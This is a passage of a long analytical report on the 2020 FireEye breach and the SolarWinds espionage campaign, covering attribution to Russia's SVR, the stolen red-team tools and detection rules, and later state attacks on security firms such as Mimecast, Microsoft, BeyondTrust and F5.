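FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, with detection rules that other organisations could use to search their own networks. SolarWinds made its own disclosure on 14 December, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024).

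FireEye's analysts had also found a way to disable SUNBURST. Before contacting its operators, the backdoor looked up an internet address, and certain answers made it shut down permanently. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers internet domain names, to use this feature as a kill switch. Mandia wrote that it made SUNBURST very difficult, if not impossible, for the intruders to use. But it did not remove them from networks they had already infiltrated. They usually switched from the backdoor to stolen logins, so the kill switch probably helped the 100 or so organisations with the most to worry about least. It mainly helped the thousands of others, which the SVR could no longer choose as new targets.

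### Why investigators blamed the SVR

FireEye did not name a country in its first announcements. It tracked the attackers as UNC2452, a provisional label for activity it could not yet link to a known group. Their techniques matched nothing in its records of 17 years of investigations. FireEye also asked Microsoft and US intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the attackers had used, and nobody had seen them before.

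Mandia therefore reasoned mostly by elimination. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the evidence was not very consistent with Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage and was most consistent with Russian behaviour. In CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*, he pointed to the keyword searches and the use of exactly the right credential for every account, and said he knew of no country other than Russia whose hackers were that disciplined. On its own, this is suggestive but not conclusive, because another country's service could be equally disciplined, and the better it was, the less FireEye would have seen of its earlier work.

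The size of the operation also pointed to a state. Based on the work that had gone into each intrusion, Microsoft's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. Smith said others in the industry had not disputed the figure when Microsoft asked them. It is still a rough guess, and it came from a victim whose source code the attackers had seen. Few people doubted that a government was responsible, though the estimate does not help identify which one.

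Smith was more direct than Mandia about the culprit, testifying that Microsoft had found substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing anywhere else, but he did not describe the evidence. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike said his company could not corroborate the US government's view that the attackers were probably Russian, though it had no information contradicting it. The attackers had removed the small marks in their code that usually help investigators connect one operation with another. CrowdStrike had investigated the break-in at SolarWinds, so its failure to find a link shows that the technical evidence there revealed little about who was responsible.

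The US and British governments formally named the SVR as responsible in April 2021. Both can draw on intercepted communications and human sources as well as traces on victims' computers, but they publish little of this material, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. In May 2022 Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, its name for the SVR's hacking group, and added a note to FireEye's original report. By then the company had spent another 17 months able to compare the campaign with the group's other operations. Together, the governments' statements and Mandiant's later decision make the attribution strong, though the evidence FireEye had published by early 2021 would not have been enough to establish it.

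### Whether anyone else would have found it

At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Mark Warner wondered whether the country would still have been unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had not detected it and chosen to disclose it. Rubio thought the operation might well have continued. Considerable evidence supports this concern. The attackers had been using SUNBURST for about eight months before FireEye's alert, and none of the nine federal agencies had publicly warned of the intrusion. Mandia wrote that the victim companies did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

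The structure of the US government's defences also helped the attackers. They ran the operation partly from servers in American data centres, where the law prevents the NSA from monitoring traffic. Agencies also had trouble learning about attacks on one another. Smith told the senators that Microsoft's contracts prohibited it from telling one part of the government that another had been attacked, so it had to ask each affected agency to tell the others. Several agencies could each have noticed something strange without anyone being able to compare what they had seen.

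But when Senator Susan Collins asked Mandia whether the campaign would have stayed hidden, he said he believed somebody would have uncovered it over time. He said nobody in government had been surprised by what he told them, because people had already sensed that something was wrong on certain networks but had not been able to find the cause. His answer is more credible because he had little reason to play down his own company's achievement.

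Schneier, in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, relays WIRED's finding that the Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The server was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. The department had therefore found the right machine six months before FireEye did, but it did not grasp the scale or significance of the activity.

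The episode weakens the claim that only FireEye could have detected the SVR. It also suggests that detecting odd behaviour was the easier part, since the discovery produced no results for half a year. FireEye added the expertise to find the cause and the willingness to publish it within days. Without FireEye, another victim or a government agency would most likely have made the connection eventually, perhaps many months later. No one can say how many more organisations the SVR would have exploited in the meantime.

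The SVR may have shortened its own campaign by going after FireEye. Among more than 17,000 potential targets, FireEye was one of the few with the people and tools to trace an intrusion back to a supplier's software. But by then the SVR had been collecting email and documents from other victims for months. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the attackers had probably already moved on to another, undiscovered way in.

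## What was stolen from FireEye and whether it was used

The red-team tools are the only loss to the SVR that FireEye has described in any detail. The intruders probably wanted information about FireEye's government customers more than the tools, because most of their searches concerned those customers. FireEye published hundreds of detection rules for the tools but very little about the customer information, so outsiders can judge the first loss much better than the second.

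### The stolen tools

FireEye did not release the stolen tools, because that would have made them available to everyone else. Palo Alto Networks, another American security firm, pointed out that outsiders had no copies to examine. Researchers therefore had to work out what the tools did from the detection rules.

Picus Security, which sells software for testing defences, published one of the more detailed analyses of the tools. Its *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* lists 60 tools and sorts them by origin. About 43 percent were publicly available tools, often with slight changes. FireEye had written another 40 percent itself, using known attack techniques. Picus's analysts could not identify the remaining 17 percent because FireEye's detection rules for them matched little more than an identifying number, but they guessed from the names that most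 were also altered public tools. SentinelOne, another security firm, also recognised many variants of open-source programs.

Most of the tools that Picus could identify help an intruder who is already inside a network. PuppyHound was a modified version of SharpHound, a free program that collects information about the accounts and machines on a Windows network. KeeFarce extracts saved passwords from a popular password manager. Another was a version of Cobalt Strike's remote-control program that used the names of ordinary Windows programs to avoid notice.

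Much of the stolen collection was already publicly available, and FireEye had packaged many of the tools in CommandoVM, a free virtual machine for testers. But FireEye also acknowledged that it had altered some public tools to get them past basic security software. The SVR could not have found those alterations, or the tools FireEye had written from scratch, anywhere else.

Some early reports overstated the size of the theft. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the intruders had taken more than 300 proprietary tools, but that was FireEye's figure for its countermeasures, or detection rules, and it wrote several rules for some tools. Picus's count of 60 is likely much closer, though it includes only tools that can be identified from the published rules.

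### What the intruders were looking for

FireEye addressed the possible theft of client data in a filing with the US financial regulator. Board Cybersecurity, a website that tracks such filings, reproduces it in full. FireEye wrote that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers" and had reached some of its internal systems. But at that point in the investigation, it had found no sign that the attacker had copied anything out of the "primary systems" where it kept clients' information from its incident-response and consulting work. It had also seen no evidence that the attacker took the data its products collect for its threat-intelligence systems. FireEye said it would contact customers directly if it discovered that the attacker had taken their information.

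Red-team testing is a kind of consulting, so the statement presumably covered the main store of red-team findings. It carries some weight because FireEye was better equipped than most victims to find evidence of a theft, but it doesn't prove that no theft occurred. The investigation was only about two weeks old, and these intruders were unusually good at removing their traces. The word "primary" also excludes other places where client information tends to collect, such as consultants' laptops and email, which the SVR targeted elsewhere in the campaign. A red-team client could not tell from the statement whether the intruders had opened a mailbox containing a draft of its report.

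The company's later account suggests that the intrusion did affect some customers. Mandiant, as the company was then called, wrote in its 2021 annual report (available through Docoh, which hosts company filings) that it had "notified affected customers and government agencies, as we deemed was required or appropriate". It did not name these customers or explain how they were affected, and its paragraph on the attack does not repeat the assurance about the primary systems. This may only be legal caution, but the simplest reading is that the intruders saw at least some information about particular customers.

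The SVR may also have wanted what FireEye knew about hackers. In a post quoted in SOC Prime's *FireEye Breach*, the security researcher Florian Roth argued that the breach was really about confidential data on high-profile hacking groups, which the intruders had possibly stolen. FireEye's assurance covered data from its products but did not mention its analysts' own files on such groups. No public evidence shows that the SVR took them. If it did, the loss would resemble Kaspersky Lab's in 2015. Mishcon de Reya's *FireEye US Government clients make for an attractive target* (2020) made that comparison the day after the announcement, on the grounds that each company was aligned with its home country. In testimony quoted by The Record, Mandia said "we may never know" what the SVR would do with the information it had gathered across the campaign.

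### The announcement

FireEye submitted its filing at 4:01 pm New York time on 8 December 2020, a minute after the stock market closed, and published its blog posts the same day. It filed under "Other Events", a heading that American companies use for news they choose to report. This fits its lawyers' advice that it had no obligation to announce the theft.

FireEye was preparing its response by 3 December, when it created the online repository for its detection rules, five days before it told the public about the theft (FireEye, 2020). During that time most other defenders did not know that a foreign intelligence service had the tools. The delay was probably worthwhile, because defenders warned earlier would have had no means of recognising the tools, and the intruders would have learned sooner that FireEye had found them.

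FireEye's first account made the breach sound more exceptional than it was in one respect. The filing said the attackers had tailored their abilities "specifically to target and attack FireEye". Five days later the company announced the SolarWinds campaign, in which it was one of many victims, and in February Mandia told the House that the attackers had tailored their methods to his company "and their other victims". The mistake is understandable, because FireEye did not yet know how the intruders had got in when it wrote the filing.

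The disclosure won a lot of praise. Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, hoped that other victims would follow FireEye's example (Warner (2020), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Mark R. Warner*). Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, wrote that FireEye had gone beyond what was required and what companies had done in the past. By contrast, RSA's 2011 letter about its own breach was vague, but FireEye had the easier task because it could give every defender a way to recognise the stolen tools. Even with full details of the theft, RSA's customers could have done little until they had new tokens.

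### What the detection rules could catch

FireEye released more than 300 countermeasures on the first day, and Mandia put the total at more than 500 by late February 2021. FireEye wrote the rules in formats that many companies' products can read, so defenders who were not its customers could also use them. It also shared them with the US Department of Homeland Security, which added them to its own products. FireEye labelled some of the rules "production", meaning they should work with little adjustment, and others "supplemental", meaning defenders would have to tune them to their own networks.

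Many of these rules were easy to evade. In *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit*, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, the security researcher John Bambenek divides a program into three parts: the code that does the work, text such as error messages and file names, and metadata that programming software leaves behind when it builds the program. Changing the code without breaking it takes a good understanding of the program, but changing the text or metadata takes almost none, and the program runs just as well afterwards. Bambenek found that many of FireEye's rules looked for text or metadata, and he expected those rules to be useful for only a short time.

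One of Bambenek's examples is a rule for Rubeus, a free tool for attacking the login system on Windows networks. The rule looks for an identifying number that the programming software assigned to the Rubeus project. The number probably has nothing to do with how Rubeus works, so a thief could replace it and the rule would no longer match. Bambenek also recalls an older rule, written by others, for a Windows flaw discovered in 2000. It searched for the words "BEAVIS" and "yep yep" because the researcher who demonstrated the flaw had made them appear in a pop-up window. The rule would have caught people who ran the demonstration unchanged, but not a serious attacker exploiting the same flaw.

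Bambenek did not think FireEye had made a mistake. He suspected, without inside knowledge, that its analysts wrote many of their rules to work out who was behind an attack, and stray text is very useful for that.

The protection FireEye's detection rules gave depended on who had the tools. If the SVR had published them, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's, thousands of less skilled attackers might have run them unchanged, and the rules would have caught many of those attacks. But the SVR itself could read the rules as easily as any defender and change the parts of the tools they matched.

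### The flaws that needed patching

FireEye published a list of 16 known software flaws along with the rules. Some of the tools relied on these flaws, so patching them would make the tools less effective. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2020. Eight were in Microsoft products, including Windows, Outlook and Exchange. Others were in the remote-access equipment that companies put on the edge of their networks. SecurityWeek noted that patches or other protective measures were available for all 16.

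Qualys (2020), a company that scans its customers' computers for flaws, announced on 22 December that it had found 7.54 million instances still unpatched on 5.29 million devices, counting both the flaws on FireEye's list and tampered versions of Orion. Eight flaws in Microsoft software accounted for 99.84 percent of the total, leaving about 12,000 other instances. Those may have deserved attention first, because a flaw in remote-access equipment can let an attacker in directly from the internet, whereas several of the Microsoft flaws are useful only to someone who has already got in.

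The figure of 7.54 million is a poor measure of the danger the theft created, because these machines were vulnerable before anyone broke into FireEye and attackers already knew about the flaws. It is better evidence of how slowly organisations install patches, even for flaws several years old. The count covers only Qualys's roughly 15,700 customers, so the worldwide total must have been higher. Qualys also had a commercial reason to publicise a large number, because it was offering a free 60-day service to help organisations deal with the problem.

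The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FireEye Security Incident* (2020) advised organisations to consider FireEye's rules, but most of its other recommendations were ordinary good practice, such as updating internet-facing software and requiring two-factor login for remote access.

### What the disclosure cost FireEye

FireEye's share price fell sharply after the company disclosed the theft, but more than recovered within two weeks. The shares had closed at $15.52 just before the announcement and fell by as much as 9.8 percent in after-hours trading that evening (Sebenius, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*, 2020). They ended the next day down 13.1 percent, according to Zacks, an investment research company. On 23 December they reached a five-year high of $25.53 (Schaeffer's Investment Research, *FireEye Stock Falters Amid Follow-Up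 To Massive Hacking Incident*, 2020), about 64 percent above their price before the disclosure.

FireEye's revenue rose 5 percent from a year earlier to a record $248 million in the last quarter of 2020, and Mandia told analysts that the discovery of the SolarWinds backdoor had increased demand, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Mandiant said in its annual report for 2021 that it had spent money responding to the attack and might have to spend more.

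FireEye's share price recovered after the company had uncovered one of the largest espionage campaigns in recent years, which frightened many organisations into buying the kind of help it sold. The recovery therefore does not show that security firms can expect to profit from admitting a breach. The 13 percent fall on the first day, when investors knew only about the theft, is probably a better guide to what an ordinary firm would face. A small testing company whose clients left after a breach might not survive long enough to recover.

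### How much the tools could help an attacker

FireEye did not believe that the theft would "greatly advance the attacker's overall capabilities". It pointed out that the tools used well-known methods that other red teams also used. FireEye had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the outside evidence mostly supports it. Picus's analysts also expected little impact on other organisations, and a service that could design SUNBURST is unlikely to have needed a modified copy of SharpHound.

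Others took the theft more seriously, at least at first. Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* quotes a New York Times report that called it the biggest known theft of such tools since the Shadow Brokers case. Sebenius drew the same comparison and quoted Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame. Chapple considered the attack "extraordinarily significant" because companies like FireEye could amass one of the world's most complete collections of cyberwarfare tools. CISA warned in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* that unauthorised users could use the tools to take control of targeted systems.

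These views conflict less than they seem to. CISA's warning was correct, since red-team tools are built to take control of systems, but it would apply equally to many programs that anyone can download. Chapple spoke on the day of the announcement, before others had studied the rules, and the contents turned out to be more ordinary than the description suggests. The New York Times itself said the NSA's tools were most likely more useful, because the US government builds its own digital weapons while FireEye largely imitated malware it had seen others use.

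Still, a capable service could find some use for the tools. SOC Prime suggested that the intruders might use other people's tools to hide their identity. An investigator who found FireEye's tools on a network might first blame a criminal who had bought a copy, or think that a legitimate test was under way. The altered public tools could also have shown the SVR which changes would get past common security products, although a service with its own skilled programmers would probably know most of this already.

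### Senator Wyden and the tools FireEye gave away

Senator Wyden raised a different complaint, about two tools that FireEye had released for free in 2019, more than a year before the SVR's theft. The tools, ADFSDump and ADFSpoof, automate Golden SAML, an attack in which the intruder forges login credentials. The SVR used this technique against some of its victims in the SolarWinds campaign.

The attack exploits the way large organisations manage logins. Many of them run a Microsoft program called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which lets employees use many services, including cloud email, with one login. After an employee logs in, AD FS issues a digital statement confirming who they are and signs it with a secret key. The other services accept any statement with a valid signature. An attacker who steals the key can therefore write and sign statements for any employee, without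 knowing their password or having their phone.

CyberArk, a company that sells protection for passwords and keys, described this attack in 2017 and released its own demonstration tool, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector*. Two of FireEye's Mandiant consultants built on CyberArk's idea and showed how to carry out a similar attack on Microsoft's AD FS, Orange Cyberdefense explains. They presented the work and released the two tools at a conference in Germany in March 2019. Their talk, *I AM AD FS AND SO CAN YOU* (Bienstock and Baker, 2019), also covered ways to protect AD FS.

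Wyden wrote to FireEye in January 2021 to ask what it had done to warn people about the technique. He complained that its February reply answered none of his questions, and he asked them again in writing after the Senate hearing. He wanted a timeline of the company's warnings to Microsoft and to US defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, with copies of the correspondence. He also asked what FireEye had told Congress and how it had defended its own network against the two tools.

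FireEye replied that it viewed the matter as "a technique versus a vulnerability". When it finds a vulnerability, it formally notifies the software's maker, which then notifies the relevant agencies. It had not done this for the AD FS technique, and it had not formally warned any government agency or Congress. Mandia listed four informal occasions on which FireEye had discussed the subject:

- In March 2019, staff talked to a Microsoft employee about the tool and heard that the AD FS team had "no feedback".
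- The same month, they mentioned the technique in the talk in Germany.
- In July 2019, they mentioned it at an informal "Tech Talk" at Fort Meade, the military base in Maryland where the NSA has its headquarters.
- In August 2020, they mentioned it again at Black Hat, a large security conference held online that year.

On its own network, FireEye wrote only that it had followed proper internal protocols and taken appropriate actions.

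The distinction between a technique and a vulnerability is real, but it doesn't fully answer Wyden. AD FS was working as Microsoft designed it, and a thief with the key was using that key as the server would, so there was no single error to patch. But a technique that no patch can stop arguably calls for more warning than an ordinary flaw, because every organisation has to protect its own key and watch for forged logins. A remark in a conference talk reaches mostly people who already follow the subject. FireEye's position would have been stronger if it had sent agencies a short formal notice when it released the tools, which would have taken very little effort.

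It is much less clear that the release helped the SVR. CyberArk had published the technique two years earlier, and Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* lists several other programs that can extract the necessary certificates, including some that come with Windows. The SVR's use of the technique therefore doesn't show that it used FireEye's tools. Less skilled attackers probably gained more from the automation, as did red teams and defenders, who could use the tools to test whether an organisation would notice such an attack.

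None of this depended on the theft, because anyone could download ADFSDump and ADFSpoof from 2019 onwards, and the SVR was already inside other victims' networks before it entered FireEye's. The episode raises the question of how a security firm should publish its research, which is separate from how well it guards what it keeps private.

### Whether anyone used the stolen tools

FireEye had seen no sign of anyone using the tools when it announced the theft, and CISA had received no reports of malicious use when it issued its alert. Mandia told Congress and financial analysts in February 2021 that there was still no evidence of use. In its annual report for 2021, Mandiant continued to treat the danger as hypothetical, describing what could happen if the tools were "used or publicly disclosed by the threat actor". As of December 2026, no public report appears to have identified an attack that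 used the stolen tools.

This is good evidence that the tools never leaked widely. When Hacking Team's exploits became public in 2015, criminals were using them within three days. FireEye's tools would have spread more slowly because they contained no zero-day exploits, but many security companies had installed the detection rules and were looking for matches. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, had searched its customers' logs. A public release, or a sale to many criminals, would almost certainly have become known within six years.

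The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence against quiet use by the SVR. Its operators routinely deleted their tools once they had working logins, and they could have changed the parts of the tools that the published rules matched. Many of the tools were also so similar to public ones that a victim might find one without realising it came from FireEye. FireEye's rule for Rubeus matches the public version, so a match shows that somebody ran Rubeus but not that they got it from FireEye. Mandiant was best placed to tell the difference because it had the originals, but it could examine only the intrusions it was called in to investigate or otherwise learned about. Buckeye's early use of NSA tools did not become public for more than three years.

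The SVR probably made little use of the tools, at least in their original form. It placed a high priority on stealth, and after 8 December 2020 defenders were watching closely for the stolen tools. Running any of them unchanged would have carried a serious risk of detection, and the SVR could do the same things by other means. It could still have studied the tools for ideas, which detection rules would not reveal.

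## State attacks on security firms after FireEye, 2020 to 2026

The SVR attacked other security companies in the campaign that breached FireEye. It broke into Mimecast and Malwarebytes, and it was probably behind a failed attempt on CrowdStrike. Three years later it read the email of Microsoft's security staff. Hackers whom investigators link to China have since targeted BeyondTrust, SentinelOne and F5. None of these companies has described a theft of red-team tools. The attackers mostly sought source code, access to customers' systems, and information about what defenders knew. These cases are therefore better evidence than FireEye's of the danger to a testing firm's findings and standing access.

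### Mimecast's connections to its customers

Mimecast filters and archives other organisations' email, so its servers need a lasting connection to customers' mail systems. Some of its products logged in to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office service, with a certificate that Mimecast had issued. In January 2021 Microsoft told Mimecast that an attacker had obtained this certificate and was using it to connect to customers' accounts from internet addresses that did not belong to Mimecast.

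About 10 percent of Mimecast's customers used this kind of connection, and the attacker was interested in fewer than 10 of them, according to *A threat actor commits a Mimecast certificate* (2021) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Mimecast (2021) put the number at "low single-digit" in its final report on the breach. The SVR had been just as selective with SolarWinds' customers. But every Mimecast customer who used the connection was at risk until the certificate stopped working.

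Mimecast offered customers a new connection and contacted them by email, by telephone and through its own software. Microsoft disabled the stolen certificate only after a majority had switched. If Microsoft had cancelled it at once, customers who relied on it would presumably have lost part of their service. Standing access is easy to revoke in principle, but a supplier may hesitate when its customers' daily work depends on the connection.

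The intruders had entered through SUNBURST, the backdoor in SolarWinds' updates, and reached a small group of Windows servers on the part of Mimecast's network that served customers. Besides the certificate, they could access, and may have copied, encrypted credentials that customers in the US and UK had created so that Mimecast could connect to their mail servers and staff directories. Mimecast knew of no case in which anyone had decrypted or misused them, but it advised the customers to reset them. Mimecast later discovered that the intruders had set up additional ways into the same servers, and it replaced every server they had compromised. The intruders had also downloaded some source code, which Mimecast thought too incomplete to run any part of its service.

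Mimecast found no evidence that the intruders had read the email it stored for customers. That finding did not cover email that customers kept with Microsoft, which the certificate gave access to. Mimecast reported that the intruders had connected to a few of those accounts but did not say whether they had read any email there.

Mandiant, then part of FireEye, worked with Mimecast on the investigation, which ended in March 2021. FireEye had announced its own breach only three months earlier and was already documenting in detail how the same intruders had breached another company. Mimecast blamed the group behind the SolarWinds attack without naming a country. The following month, the US and British governments attributed that attack to Russia's SVR.

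### Two routes to a security firm's email

On 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye published its findings about SolarWinds, Microsoft warned Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike about suspicious activity in their Microsoft accounts. Neither company used SolarWinds' software.

Malwarebytes, which sells antivirus software, still had an email-protection product in its Microsoft 365 system that it no longer actively used but that could still read messages. The attackers added their own credential to the product's account and could then request email as the product. Malwarebytes (2021) concluded that they had reached only "a limited subset of internal company emails". The company also checked its source code and its build and delivery process, and took its finished programs apart as FireEye had done with Orion, but found no tampering.

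Even a "limited" amount of email could be valuable to the SVR, since a few mailboxes belonging to researchers who study Russian malware could be worth more to it than hundreds from the sales department. Malwarebytes did not say whose messages the attackers had read or for how long. The company attributed the intrusion to the group behind the SolarWinds attack, based on the group's methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Malwarebytes’ Office 365 tenant* (2021), an entry in the American think tank's list of state cyber operations, names Russia as the suspected sponsor.

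The attempt on CrowdStrike went through a reseller that sold it Microsoft Office licences and had an account for managing them. Microsoft found abnormal activity in this account over a 17-hour period several months earlier. Somebody had used it to try to read CrowdStrike's email and failed because CrowdStrike did not keep its email with Microsoft. CrowdStrike (2020) attributed this to its secure design. That may be right, but the same attempt might have succeeded against a customer of the reseller that did use Microsoft's email.

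CrowdStrike also found it surprisingly hard to work out what access its resellers had. Some of the information was visible only to administrators with the highest level of permission and could not be collected automatically. The company released a free tool to help others review their permissions, but users still had to look up resellers' access by hand. If a leading security firm had this much trouble, many ordinary companies probably have suppliers with standing access that nobody has reviewed in years.

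The evidence that the SVR was responsible is weaker in this case. CrowdStrike said it had not attributed the attempt to anyone and knew of no connection to SUNBURST. In a Reuters story carried by VOA, two unnamed people familiar with the company's investigation said the SolarWinds hackers were behind it. The method and timing are consistent with that claim, but no named source has made it.

### What Microsoft's security staff knew about the SVR

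Microsoft is a large seller of security software, although it earns most of its money from other products. In late November 2023, the SVR hackers it tracks as Midnight Blizzard broke into the company through password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. One password worked on an old test account, which had permissions that let the hackers read some of the company's email.

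According to Microsoft (2024), the attackers accessed a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Its security team detected them on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after they got in, and the company announced the breach a week later. Microsoft made the attribution itself.

The investigation indicated that the intruders had initially searched for information about Midnight Blizzard. Brad Smith could only guess at this motive in 2021, but this time Microsoft could see what the intruders were looking for. That information could help them abandon servers Microsoft had identified and avoid methods its staff had learned to recognise. The intruders at Kaspersky Lab appear to have wanted similar information in 2015.

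In January Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' systems, its own source code or its AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they were using information from the stolen email to break into other parts of the company, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. The stolen email contained what Microsoft called "secrets", a term that usually covers passwords and keys. Some had appeared in emails with customers, and Microsoft was contacting those customers as it found their secrets. The hackers had also increased their password spraying in February to as much as 10 times the January level. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it runs for customers.

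The US government was one of the customers affected. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to federal agencies dated 2 April, said that the hackers had taken correspondence between civilian agencies and Microsoft.

Microsoft's January statement may have been accurate at the time, but it was out of date in less than two months. FireEye gave its assurance about client data at a similarly early stage. The Microsoft case also shows the particular risk of email. A testing firm can keep its reports in a well-protected database and still have draft findings, questions from clients and captured passwords spread across dozens of mailboxes.

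### The key that led into the US Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff see and control other people's computers remotely. An intruder who takes over the software can do the same without writing malware.

The Stack reported that BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December 2024 and confirmed three days later that it affected a "limited" number of customers of its hosted service. The attackers had obtained an API key, a secret that one program uses to prove its identity to another. The key let them reset the passwords of accounts within the service. Help Net Security's *CISA says Treasury was the only US agency breached via BeyondTrust* reports that BeyondTrust revoked the key, shut off the affected customers' systems and notified those customers. The company later found two flaws in its products and concluded that the attackers had exploited one of them.

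The US Treasury was among the customers. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by The Stack, Aditi Hardikar, an assistant secretary, wrote that the attackers had used the stolen key to override the service's security, remotely entered some workstations in the Treasury's headquarters offices, and read unclassified documents kept by the workstations' users. The Treasury attributed the attack to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. Treasury staff manage US economic sanctions, so even unclassified papers could be valuable to a foreign government. CISA said no other federal agency had been breached in this way.

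BeyondTrust's attackers had far less left to do than the thieves who stole RSA's seeds, who still needed a user's password or PIN. The Treasury could have done little to prevent the intrusion, other than not use the service, because the key the attackers used belonged to BeyondTrust.

### SentinelOne and its hardware supplier

SentinelOne, an American company that sells software for detecting attacks on computers, has described two episodes in which hackers failed to get into its systems. In October 2024 its researchers saw somebody probing its internet-facing servers. The company's report *Follow the Smoke* concludes with high confidence that the hackers only checked which servers were available, probably to prepare for a later attack. According to another of its reports, *Top Tier Target*, the same hackers also scouted specific high-value organisations that SentinelOne protects.

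The other episode was an intrusion in early 2025 at the company that handled computer hardware for SentinelOne's employees. Such a supplier's records may show a spy which employee has which machine, and an intruder might be able to tamper with a computer before it reaches its user. SentinelOne advises companies in this position to check their equipment and the standard software they install on new machines immediately, without waiting for proof. It checked its own hardware, software and network and found no sign of compromise.

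It is doubtful that the supplier intrusion was an attack on SentinelOne. The hackers used the same malware, ShadowPad, against more than 70 organisations worldwide between July 2024 and March 2025. SentinelOne says it is unclear whether they were targeting the supplier itself or its clients. With so many victims, they may have broken into the supplier without knowing or caring whose computers it handled. The probing of SentinelOne's own servers is stronger evidence of deliberate interest in the company, although it was much less serious.

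SentinelOne attributed both episodes to hackers linked to China. Several suspected Chinese groups use ShadowPad, which is not publicly available, and the servers used for the probing resembled those in an attack on a South Asian government body that month. SentinelOne was less certain which group was responsible, because Chinese groups often share tools and one contractor may manage servers for several of them. The company sells protection against such groups, so it benefits from publicity about them, but it published enough technical detail for competitors to check much of its reasoning.

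North Korea has tried to get people hired at SentinelOne. The company has linked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 job applications to North Korean workers who seek remote jobs at Western technology companies. Some applied to join the team that researches hackers. SentinelOne describes a network of front companies for laundering the proceeds, so many of the applicants may mainly want the salary. Even so, anyone hired would have legitimate access to company systems. Security-testing firms that hire remote staff face the same risk, and their new employees may soon handle findings about clients' security.

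### F5's source code and unfixed flaws

F5 makes BIG-IP, a group of products that spread incoming traffic across an organisation's servers and help protect its applications. Its customers include government agencies and 85 percent of the Fortune 500. In October 2025 F5 announced that hackers working for a state had been inside its network and taken some of BIG-IP's source code, along with information about flaws F5 had not yet fixed or disclosed.

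F5 discovered the intruders on 9 August 2025. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) cites people briefed by the company who said the hackers had been there since late 2023. They said the hackers got in through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. F5 declined to comment on this, but its security chief conceded in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that its controls had been "uneven". Bit9 had similarly failed to use its own product on some of its computers.

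After establishing themselves, the hackers did almost nothing for more than a year, one of the people told Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal republished. Companies keep logs of activity on their networks, but storing them is expensive, so many delete them after about a year. If an intruder waits that long, the logs showing how they got in and what they did first may be gone.

F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among the undisclosed ones and of nobody exploiting them, but it based this on the logs that were still available. It also could not say much about what the thieves might find by studying the source code. Security experts mainly worried that they would discover new flaws, which F5 could not patch until it had found them too.

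Of all these thefts, the theft of F5's flaw information is the closest to the loss of a red team's findings, since the thieves learned about weaknesses before anyone had repaired them. F5 could fix each flaw once, in its own product, and send the update to everybody, whereas a red-team firm cannot repair its clients' networks, and each client has to work through its own list. By 22 October customers had downloaded F5's new versions 24,000 times. But F5's loss put far more organisations at risk at the same time, and its customers learned of it more than two months after F5 did. F5 said it had tried to disclose the breach promptly and had worked closely with law enforcement.

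The hackers also took files about a small percentage of customers from a system F5's staff used to share knowledge. The files were mostly internal notes, including information for solving customers' technical problems. F5 had no evidence that anyone had reached its main systems for customer records and support cases. FireEye had given a similar assurance about its "primary systems", but in F5's case the intruders are known to have found customer information elsewhere.

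F5 found no sign that the hackers had altered its source code or the systems that build its software, and two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, agreed after reviewing the finding. F5 also hired CrowdStrike and Mandiant, so four other security firms got a close view of its weaknesses. The SVR had already broken into FireEye, Mandiant's former parent, and had probably tried to read CrowdStrike's email. Large companies often hire the same few specialists after a breach, and each job makes those specialists a more attractive target for spies.

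The US government has not publicly said which country was responsible. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, quotes CISA's description of the hackers as "nation-state affiliated". In the Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, unnamed people said the hackers worked for China. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless. The same unnamed people said the hackers had used Brickstorm, malware that Mandiant associates with a suspected Chinese group. China is therefore the most likely culprit, but the public evidence against it is much weaker than the evidence against the SVR.

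CISA ordered federal agencies to find and update their F5 products within a week. F5's shares fell by more than 10 percent on 16 October, compared with 13 percent for FireEye on the day after its announcement.

### A market for stolen exploits

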